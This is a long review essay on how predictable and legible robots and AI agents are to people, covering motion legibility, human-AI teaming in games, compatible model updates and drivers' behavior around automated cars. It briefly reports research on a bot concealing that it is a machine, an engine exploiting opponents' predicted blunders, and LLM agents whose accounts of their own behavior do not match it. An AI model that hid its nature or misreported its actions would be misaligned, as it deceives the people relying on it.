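With the lean, the path cost is 1 above the minimum for going right and 3 above the minimum for going left, so the observer assigns "right" a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88. This legibility reduces efficiency by 10%. It also lowers the predictability score to e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the straight path's, so a person who already knew the goal would find the lean odd.

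The 88% depends on how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) represents this expectation with a coefficient that multiplies the cost. The figures above use a coefficient of 1. If the observer expected rather sloppy motion, represented by a coefficient of 0.1, the same lean would raise the belief in "right" to only 55%.

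Whether legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since veering to either side would suggest a different object.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the conflict occurs in practice. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person heading for one of two targets. Exaggerated motion helped them identify the target. It averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for direct motion and 2.5 for random guessing. Participants rated direct motion as closer to what they had imagined, but only for the dot and the person. Both effects were small.

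An experiment with the robot HERB shows how hard it can be to find the right cost function. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach for the object. Each described a different path, so no single motion could have been predictable to all five. One person thought the robot's hand was too big to get past the other object, and another thought the robot would push against that object for support.

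An optimal agent minimizes its own cost function, while a predictable agent minimizes the one the observer thinks it has. Optimal and predictable behavior coincide only if the observer is right about the agent's goals and abilities.

### When a signal looks like a fault

When a robot could be heading for either of two goals, the legibility formula always gives a higher score to a path that leans further from the wrong one, however absurd the path becomes. But real observers could also conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else.

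Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point where this happens by capping the cost of the dot's path at different levels. Among 297 participants, legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then leveled off. The team then showed 90 people only the first half of the motion. These viewers were less confident about the goal at a cap of 320 than at 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target.

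*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds this possibility to the formula as an "unknown" explanation that fits every behavior equally well, but none very well. In the arm example, suppose this explanation has a fixed weight of 0.01, while a perfectly direct path to a goal has a weight of 1. The modest lean still works, and the observer's belief in "right" is 86%. Now suppose the robot swings so far out that the total cost is 15, or 25 if the goal were left. The original formula makes the observer practically certain of "right." With the unknown explanation included, that belief is only 40%, and the observer thinks it more likely that something else is going on.

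Sreedharan and colleagues found a similar pattern with an office robot on a grid. They told participants that it might be fetching coffee or mail or doing some other task, and added a plant and a trash bin to the picture. One group saw a roundabout path that made the mail unreachable, which should have pointed to coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was fetching neither. When another group saw a more direct path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. An agent that behaves unusually to signal its goal may therefore seem strange to people without making the goal any clearer.

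### Explicability, transparency and consistency

An agent's behavior is explicable if it fits the observer's model of the agent, even if that model is wrong. This is close to predictability in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense, but research on predictable motion usually assumes the observer's model is right. That assumption is reasonable for reaching, where most people expect a roughly straight path, but less so for self-driving cars. A car may change lanes sharply because its sensors and steering allow it to, while its passenger thinks it is being reckless.

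Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, choose the plan π that minimizes

c(π) + δ(π, π′)

where c is the plan's cost to the agent, π′ is the plan that the observer expects and δ measures how different the two plans are. They estimated δ from the judgments of 20 licensed drivers, who marked each action of a simulated car as explicable or not. Signaling after a lane change was inexplicable, for example, while signaling before it was fine. In all 13 test problems, people rated the explicable plan above the cheapest one, and in seven it also cost more.

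*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) uses "predictable" more narrowly, for behavior that leaves little doubt about what comes next. A plan can be explicable but unpredictable if several sensible plans begin the same way, and it can also be predictable but inexplicable. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5 and leaves the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 unclear. Starting at target 1 looks odd, but then almost everyone can guess that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow.

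Explicable behavior can mislead an observer whose model is wrong, because an agent that acts to fit the model reinforces the mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie. A wave-smoothing car that imitated a cautious human driver would not surprise people, but they would not learn its purpose from watching it.

Transparency, in the ordinary sense, means disclosing how an agent works. Jang and colleagues were transparent in publishing the reward they used to train the Nashville cars, but this did not help a driver who had to interpret a gap in traffic. Chakraborti and colleagues, however, use "transparency" as another word for legibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" to mean roughly this ordinary kind of transparency, making an AI agent's planning and reasoning understandable to the people it affects.

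An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way whenever the conditions are the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by giving AI agents the same task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They define "predictability" separately, as whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.

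Consistency helps observers only if they can tell when the conditions are the same. A car that always slows for congestion a kilometer ahead is consistent, but a driver who can't see the congestion will notice only that the car slows on some mornings and not on others, for no apparent reason.

### Why it is hard to recognize an agent that acts for the system

That driver's problem is part of a more general argument that people cannot safely predict system-optimizing agents:

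1. People make sense of behavior by looking for a goal that it serves efficiently.
2. They assume that the agent is looking after itself.
3. A system-optimizing agent often acts against its own interest.
4. It responds to facts that the people around it cannot see.
5. People who cannot explain an agent's behavior cannot predict it.

People seem to look for goals in the actions they watch. Dragan and Srinivasa cite psychological research in which even infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its apparent goal, and other work that extends the finding to robots.

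The assumption of self-interest has less support. In the robot experiments, participants chose among goals that the researchers had named, so the results don't show which motives people would have come up with on their own. Drivers also know that others sometimes give way out of courtesy, so they can presumably imagine a car that helps.

Even without this assumption, a helpful car could be hard to recognize because such cars are rare. Suppose that 2 in every 100 cars smooth waves and always leave a long gap, which is about the share on the Friday of the Nashville test. Another 10 have hesitant drivers who leave a long gap half the time, and no other cars leave one. A long gap then comes from a helper only 2 times in 7, so a driver who knows these rates should still guess that the driver ahead is hesitant. With 20 helpers and the same 10 hesitant drivers, the gap would come from a helper 80%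 of the time. The example is invented, but it suggests that misreading is a bigger problem for a small minority of agents than for a large one.

How much the agent acts against its own interest depends on the task. A car clearly acts against its own interest when it takes a road 4 minutes slower to spare others, but a car that smooths stop-and-go waves may not, since in simulations it saved fuel for itself as well as for the cars behind it. A driver behind it who understood these waves could explain its behavior by self-interest alone.

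*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) lists unequal information among the reasons that people find robots hard to understand, along with differences between the robot's model of the task and the person's. But designers partly control how much an agent relies on information that people lack. The Nashville speed planner drew on data from far down the road, while the proportional-integral controller on the Arizona ring used only what the car itself could measure.

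The argument is weakest where it moves from explaining behavior to predicting it. A driver behind the research car in Arizona could notice that it kept a steady speed when the car ahead sped away, even without knowing about traffic waves. Its behavior may have seemed inexplicable at first but soon become predictable. The car was probably easier to anticipate than a human driver in a wave, who keeps accelerating and braking, though the experiment did not test this. Chakraborti and colleagues also suspect that explicability matters less once people get used to an agent's quirks.

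Holding the average speed can therefore serve the whole system and be easy to predict, as long as the speed looks steady to other drivers. If a planner suddenly lowers the target speed because of a jam that nearby drivers can't see, the driver behind has to guess what the car will do. Designers could limit how quickly the target changes, but the car would then react more slowly to changes in traffic. Even when the speed is steady, a driver in the next lane can't tell from it whether the car will let them in.

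Steady rules are less suitable for choosing routes, where Brown and Marden proved that simple ones can backfire. Predictability also matters less there, because other drivers respond mainly to how long each road takes and rarely need to know where a particular car will turn.

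## What experiments show about trading performance for predictability

Limiting how quickly a wave-smoothing car changes its speed makes the car easier to anticipate but sacrifices some performance. Researchers have measured such tradeoffs mostly in games and simple decision tasks, where they can pair people with different software agents and compare scores. In several experiments from 2019 to 2024, the agent that performed best alone was not the best partner. Although the systems tested are now old, the main reason for this result has little to do with how advanced they were.

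### Cooks that practiced with copies of themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. Some agents practiced with copies of themselves (self-play), some within a population of similar agents, and some with a model of human play. The team recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen layout, fitted the human model to some of them and used the rest to build a separate simulated person for testing.

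Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each with only one kind of agent. The agent that had practiced with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in tests with simulated people.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, one of them used only the top pot and stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if their partner would go around in a particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These habits hadn't hurt their performance in training because their training partners were copies of themselves with the same habits.

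Let R(a, b) be the score when the agent does a and its partner responds with b. Self-play favors the action with the highest

max over b of R(a, b)

because a well-trained copy gives the best response. With people, the agent should instead choose the action with the highest

Σ P(b | a) · R(a, b)

where P(b | a) is the probability that a person responds to a with b. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one option pays 8 if the partner responds well and 1 if not. Suppose there is also a safe option that always pays 5. If people respond well with probability p, the risky option pays 1 + 7p on average, so it is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that practices with its copies never finds this out.

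In competitive games, overestimating the other player is harmless, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only adds to the agent's score. This helps explain how self-play could produce superhuman Go players without producing good teammates.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the human model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so practicing with it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because the agents trained in a population should also have been more robust but had similar problems. The human model was also very inaccurate in two of the kitchens, and the agent trained with it did worse there.

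Later work partly supports both explanations. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle several different ways of playing and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents whose teams beat the average score for playing with an expert human, though the difference was barely statistically significant. But variety helps only if it includes what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup while the agent kept to the high-scoring plan of making onion soup, so they ended up with a worthless soup containing both ingredients.

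### The same score, but a partner people disliked

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and can tell each other only the color or number of some cards. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. Agents trained by self-play can settle on private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention one in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

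*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared two of the strongest Hanabi agents of the time: SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and Other-Play, which learned by trial and error using a method designed to prevent private codes. In earlier tests with copies of themselves, SmartBot had averaged 23.0 points and Other-Play 24.1. In this study, 29 adults each played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

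Players' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and found it more reliable. Only the question about mental workload had no clear winner, partly because some players had stopped trying to work with Other-Play. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

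Three players reached 24 points with Other-Play, the highest score anyone got with that agent. Over three games, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is harder with an unpredictable partner.

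The experiment had too few people and games to establish that the two agents were equally good partners. Scores also rose between the first set of games and the second, so people were still learning. People may come to dislike an unusual partner within six games, before they have had time to get used to it.

A larger study gives some support to the preference result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment with 241 people and a range of Hanabi agents, including SmartBot and one that played random legal moves. A team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures did, such as how varied the agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents.

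However, an agent that plays well with other software may still play poorly with people. Siu and colleagues list results for an earlier agent that averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself, 21.1 with other agents and only 9.2 with people. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). These averages come from tests under different conditions, and *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that people online often abandon games once a perfect score is no longer possible, so small differences mean little. But the drop from 21.1 to 9.2 is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

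### Chess engines that play worse and win more

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured what an agent gives up to suit a weaker partner. In their tag-team chess, each team has a strong and a weak player who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays it. The weak players were copies of Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. One team's strong player was Leela, a superhuman engine, and the other's was an engine the researchers had adapted to play with Maia.

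The most successful adapted engine looked a short way ahead, considered every possible outcome of the coin tosses and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, where 50% is an even score. In ordinary chess against Leela, the same engine scored only 14%.

The adapted engine lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of its winning chances on each of its own moves, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Compared with Leela, the adapted engine therefore lost 0.21 points more per move on its own moves but 0.84 points less on its partner's.

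That gain came partly from the engine being a better partner and partly from it setting up positions in which the other team's Maia was likely to blunder, which helped explain why that Maia did worse. An agent that can predict people well enough to help them can also use those predictions against them.

The experiment's main limitation is that no people took part. The engine also had an accurate model of the other players, which an agent working with people would not have. When the researchers replaced the standard Maia with models of 23 individual players, and let the engine use only a generic model of someone at about the same level, its median score fell to 53.3%. It still had a statistically significant advantage with 18 of the 23. Engines trained to play with Maia lost when paired with a weak partner of a very different style, because they had adapted to only one kind of weak player.

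### More accurate software, worse decisions

People can learn when to rely on a system, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's advice on elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining errors now concern elderly patients, so the doctor may make worse decisions with the more accurate program.

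They define the compatibility of an update as

cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1, however many old errors remain.

To test whether compatibility matters, the team hired online workers to label 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from a program called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The correct labels were random, so workers could learn nothing useful except when Marvin made mistakes, for example on all blue squares.

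Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and these workers did better than before. For others, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved.

The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who always knew when Marvin was right would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update was therefore worth at most 15 cents, less than a worker lost by accepting one piece of bad advice. Where mistakes do less harm or the update brings a larger improvement, accuracy could easily matter more than compatibility.

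The paper's description of the experiment doesn't give the number of workers, so the precision of the result is hard to judge. Performance stabilized again after the disruption, as people learned the new pattern of errors. The harm from an incompatible update may therefore be largest soon after it arrives, which would make frequent updates a greater problem than rare ones.

Incompatible updates seem to be common unless developers try to avoid them. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data made every program more accurate, but the new versions made mistakes on 24% to 60% of the cases the old versions had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40).

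The proposed remedy is to train the new version to minimize L + λD, where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of that extra penalty. Raising λ a little made updates more compatible with almost no loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to 1 reduced accuracy noticeably more.

### What people infer from a right answer

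Even if a system never changes, nobody can try it on every question, so people see a few answers and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in an online survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, so well over a thousand people probably took part.

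For most random pairs, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well.

One of the paper's examples shows that a more capable model can be less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would consider easier. Someone who sees the second model solve hard problems may trust it with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each, they get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while a user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets 100 right answers and none wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the weaker model is the better choice.

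Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models for this effect. They scored each by

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is a person's belief that it will be correct, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters. They then divided by the highest possible score. A cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure corresponds to α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569, for users who required 50% confidence. For those who required 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

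That reversal reflects a small difference in people's confidence. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. The scores imply that their average confidence in those answers was a little over 60% for both models, and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. These confidence levels are also BERT's estimates, based on a single earlier answer and 500 sampled pairs of questions. The experiment is good evidence that people misjudge where language models will fail, but weak evidence that they misjudge better models more.

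### When disclosure reduces cooperation

Telling people they are dealing with a machine should help them anticipate what it will do. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found that telling them can also make them less willing to cooperate. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. About half played with a person and half with a bot. Within each group, the researchers told some people the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told others the opposite.

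People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with other people, whatever they believed about their partner. Cooperation with the bot stayed steady because it rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional defections and punished persistent ones, while cooperation between people declined. But people who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the bot's advantage.

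The gap wasn't statistically significant in the first round. It appeared in the second and third, even when the partners had behaved identically, and lasted through all 50 rounds. The bot's learning may have helped the gap persist. The bot came to expect less from people who knew what it was, and these lower expectations made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The researchers told another 190 people that treating the bot like a human usually leads to better results, but this information made practically no difference.

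The players could choose only between cooperating and defecting, and they met only one kind of bot, so the ten-point figure may not apply to other settings. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that people might prefer a known machine in some situations, such as when giving negative feedback. They also point out that a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. Any gain from hiding this fact therefore depends on deceiving people without their consent, which is a strong reason to accept some loss of cooperation.

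### What newer systems have changed

Modern language models can explain themselves, which the cooking and Hanabi agents could not, but the evidence so far suggests that these explanations do little to help people predict what the models will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study is small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result fits Vafa and colleagues' concern that people become more confident without becoming much better at predicting the model.

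Working with an agent regularly doesn't seem to remove the uncertainty either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, 62.6% of survey respondents expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. This figure reflects people's opinions of their agents, not how well they can predict them. Some doubt is healthy, and it may show that these users are less overconfident than the people in the GPT-4 experiment.

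Compatible updates are also a problem for coding agents that learn a user's preferences, because their behavior can change even without a new release. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) identifies a tension between adapting to users and staying predictable. Its prototype shows users what the agent has learned from them and when the agent will apply it.

The mechanism behind the cooking results also appears in language models. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a six-round cooperation game with each of five agents prompted to show different personalities. People cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but language models that predicted people's choices from their decisions and conversations gave nearly the same forecasts for both agents. An agent that relied on such forecasts would misjudge how people respond to its own manner.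 This is the same P(b | a) that self-play agents get wrong.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) also found that, when making decisions in pairs, language model agents moved toward their partner's position about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. Someone who looked only at the final decisions would have missed this difference. The agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little connection to how much they had compromised, so asking an agent about its behavior is a poor substitute for observing it.

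### When predictability costs performance and when it adds to it

Predictability raises joint performance if it improves other people's actions by more than it worsens the agent's own. The chess engine plays moves that suit a weaker player. When it plays alone, these moves are worse, and it scores 14% against Leela. When a weaker player has to continue from its positions, the same style helps its team score 66.5%.

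Trading performance for predictability tends to help when people must act on a guess about the agent and a wrong guess has serious consequences. Marvin's compatible update is the clearest example with human participants. The cooking experiment suggests the same, although the benefit there came mainly from the agent's ability to predict people and only partly from people's ability to predict the agent.

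Making an agent predictable is more likely to lower performance with no benefit in return where people's responses barely affect the result, or where they respond to something other than the agent's behavior. An automated car choosing a route is close to the second case, since other drivers react to travel times. Forcing an update to repeat nearly all of the old version's correct answers can also lower accuracy by more than users' familiarity makes up for. Hanabi is harder to classify. The more understandable partner brought no measurable gain in points, but people who can choose their partner may refuse to work with one they can't understand, and then its score doesn't matter.

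A wave-smoothing car probably faces both situations on the same trip. In a single lane, the driver behind it only has to follow, so the car can calm traffic even if that driver doesn't know why it leaves a gap. But when a driver in the next lane is deciding whether to move into the gap, the outcome depends on what that driver expects the car to do, so it could be worth giving up a little smoothness to make clear what the car will do.

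## How people change their behavior around automated agents

A driver's expectations of a nearby car may depend as much on whether it looks automated as on how it drives. Behavioral adaptation is any change in what people do because automated agents are present, whether or not the people intend to gain from it. Some drivers deliberately take advantage of cautious automated cars, but most measurements are of subtler changes, such as how closely people follow an automated car and how readily they give way.

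### Following a car that looks automated

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) had ten people each make 14 runs behind another car at up to 60 kilometers per hour. When the automated car looked like any other, people followed it as they would a human-driven one. When they could recognize it, some followed more closely, others left a larger gap and the rest drove as before. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the drivers were responding to their trust in the technology, not to how the car drove. Ten drivers are too few to show how common each reaction is.

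A simulator experiment in Delft weakly supports the same conclusion. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah had 47 people follow a car that looked either automated or ordinary, as reported in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (2026). Earlier in the route, the drivers had met cars that either kept strictly to the speed limit and a constant gap or drove more loosely, like people. In the stretch used for the analysis, the car ahead differed only in appearance.

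People stopped 1.3 to 1.6 meters closer behind a car that looked automated. The driving style they had seen earlier had no clear effect. The median time gap was 0.45 seconds shorter behind a car that looked automated and belonged to the strict group. The abstract presents shorter gaps as a finding, but this difference was not statistically significant. Age had a larger effect than appearance, with drivers over 70 leaving about 4 meters more at a standstill than the youngest group.

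Reddy and colleagues review earlier measurements of how automated agents affect people's behavior, which disagree even about the direction of the effect. Wen, Cui and Jian used recordings from Waymo's robotaxis. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi used a simulator, as did de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij.

| Measurement | Could drivers recognize the automated cars? | Time gap with human-driven cars | Time gap with automated cars |
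|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, real roads | Yes | 2.38 s | 2.23 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, highway | No | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, on-ramps | No | 2.3 s | 1.3 s |
| de Zwart and colleagues, all other cars automated | No | 2.09 s | 1.35 s |

Differences between the simulated cars probably explain part of the conflict. De Zwart and colleagues' automated cars kept shorter gaps than people do, while Aramrattana and colleagues' kept longer ones, so on the highway people may have copied the traffic around them. The on-ramp scenario was also more congested, which could explain the short gaps there.

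Later papers summarize the Waymo result on steadiness in opposite ways. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that people drove less steadily behind Waymo cars, while *MetaFollower* (2024) reports that they drove more steadily. Reddy and colleagues report that speeds varied more behind Waymo cars in slow traffic and less in fast traffic, which would make each summary partly right.

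The recordings can't show whether people react to a car's looks or to its driving, because Waymo's cars are easy to tell apart from others, as *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) points out. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the recordings with independently collected data from Phoenix and concluded that models built on Waymo's data alone may understate how variable and risky real driving is.

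*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers were more cautious when the share of automated trucks was higher. The time they spent at short following gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. As in Delft, differences between individual drivers had a larger effect than anything the experimenters varied.

The Nashville wave-smoothing controller was trained with simulated drivers behind it who followed the same formula whatever was ahead of them. If real drivers follow more closely when they recognize the car ahead as automated, they have less time to react and are more likely to amplify any wave that gets past it. An unmarked car may avoid this problem, but it gives people no hint that it will drive differently.

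### A sign that says "self-driving"

Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, tested visible signs of automation on Maryland highways in 2019. They drove a Cadillac that sometimes looked ordinary and sometimes had "self-driving" lettering, equipment on the roof and an illuminated sign reading "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF." A researcher always sat at the wheel. On half the trips, a driver-assistance system steered and kept to the speed limit while the researcher kept their hands out of sight.

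| Behavior of nearby drivers | No signs | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for more than 2 seconds while passing | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Looked surprised while passing | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Moved a lane farther away while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Tailgated, among drivers following | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Left a gap under 0.6 seconds when moving in front | 11.8% | 13.5% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, averaging 5.5 to 6 seconds instead of about 4.5. The car's actual driving style made no significant difference to glances, surprise, tailgating or close cut-ins, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people respond to what they think a car is.

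Novelty probably explains much of this, since no company was testing automated cars in the area at the time. But the sign's message seems to have mattered too. When it read "Automation ON," 9.8% of followers tailgated, compared with 14.1% when it read "Automation OFF." This difference was one significant result among many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The person recording glances and expressions also knew which sign was showing.

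The long glances are the most worrying result because earlier research links looking away from the road for more than two seconds to a higher risk of crashing. A label meant to help people anticipate a car can also distract them, at least until they get used to it.

### Giving way when the car will swerve by itself

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people online to play a driving game in 150 pairs. The two players drove small robot cars by remote control toward each other on a single-lane road and had to work out who would give way. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and each player earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly.

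Let b be the payoff for driving straight through and c the amount a driver loses by leaving the road. If one driver gives way and the other goes straight, the first gets b − c and the second gets b. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. Two players who take turns giving way average b − c/2 each, which is more than the b − c each would get if both swerved every time.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came too close to the other car. Others had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment. A third group had both systems, and a fourth had neither. Players knew that the other player's car had the same equipment. Half the pairs could also send two messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

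With automatic steering, if both players go straight, each gets b − c\*, where c\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. As long as c\* is no larger than c, going straight is never worse than giving way, whatever the other player does.

| Equipment | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
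| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds with no equipment, 48.6% with automatic braking and 4.7% with automatic steering. Automatic braking gave people time to see what the other driver was doing. With automatic steering, they drove faster, seldom sent messages and let the machine swerve for them.

Players with automatic steering earned about 12 cents more per round than players with no equipment, and they crashed less. They stopped giving way because giving way was no longer profitable.

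The group with both systems is better evidence that something besides the payoffs changed. An automatic swerve reduced their payoff more than a voluntary one, so taking turns was still the best strategy. Yet even when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 32% for players with only automatic braking. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing a shared problem once a machine will solve it for them.

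Players adapted quickly when the researchers switched automatic steering on after the fifth round, but the effect persisted when they switched it off. Players were told about the change, yet they gave way hardly more often than if the steering had stayed on. With 15 pairs and five remaining rounds, the experiment could easily have missed a slow recovery. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had another 120 pairs drive either physical robot cars or virtual ones. They found that the physical setting encouraged people to communicate and return favors, but that automatic steering more than cancelled this out.

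These players were using automation themselves, not facing an independent automated agent, so the results apply more to the owners of automated cars than to the people around them. They still suggest a drawback that a traffic model would miss, which is that owners whose cars resolve every conflict safely may get less practice at giving way to others and become less interested in doing so.

### How often people run into robotaxis

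Robotaxis provide a much larger, though uncontrolled, test of these questions. If people find the cars hard to anticipate, the most likely sign is human drivers rear-ending them.

*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) covers collisions in California from 2014 to early 2020. Other drivers hit automated test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for ordinary cars in a large US driving study. Both figures include minor contacts.

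Some of the difference comes from where the cars drove. Ordinary cars in business and industrial districts had a rate of 7.6, and Waymo's test cars, which drove mostly around the suburban city of Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, with overlapping margins of error. Other drivers were also more likely to hit a test car that had stopped than one that was moving. Goodall infers that the cars' choices about where and when to stop at intersections are a more plausible cause than sudden braking. For instance, a driver who expects the car ahead to pull out may already be looking for a gap in the traffic.

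Newer evidence on driverless cars is much better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis, covers July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers read companies' crash descriptions and judged which collisions a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

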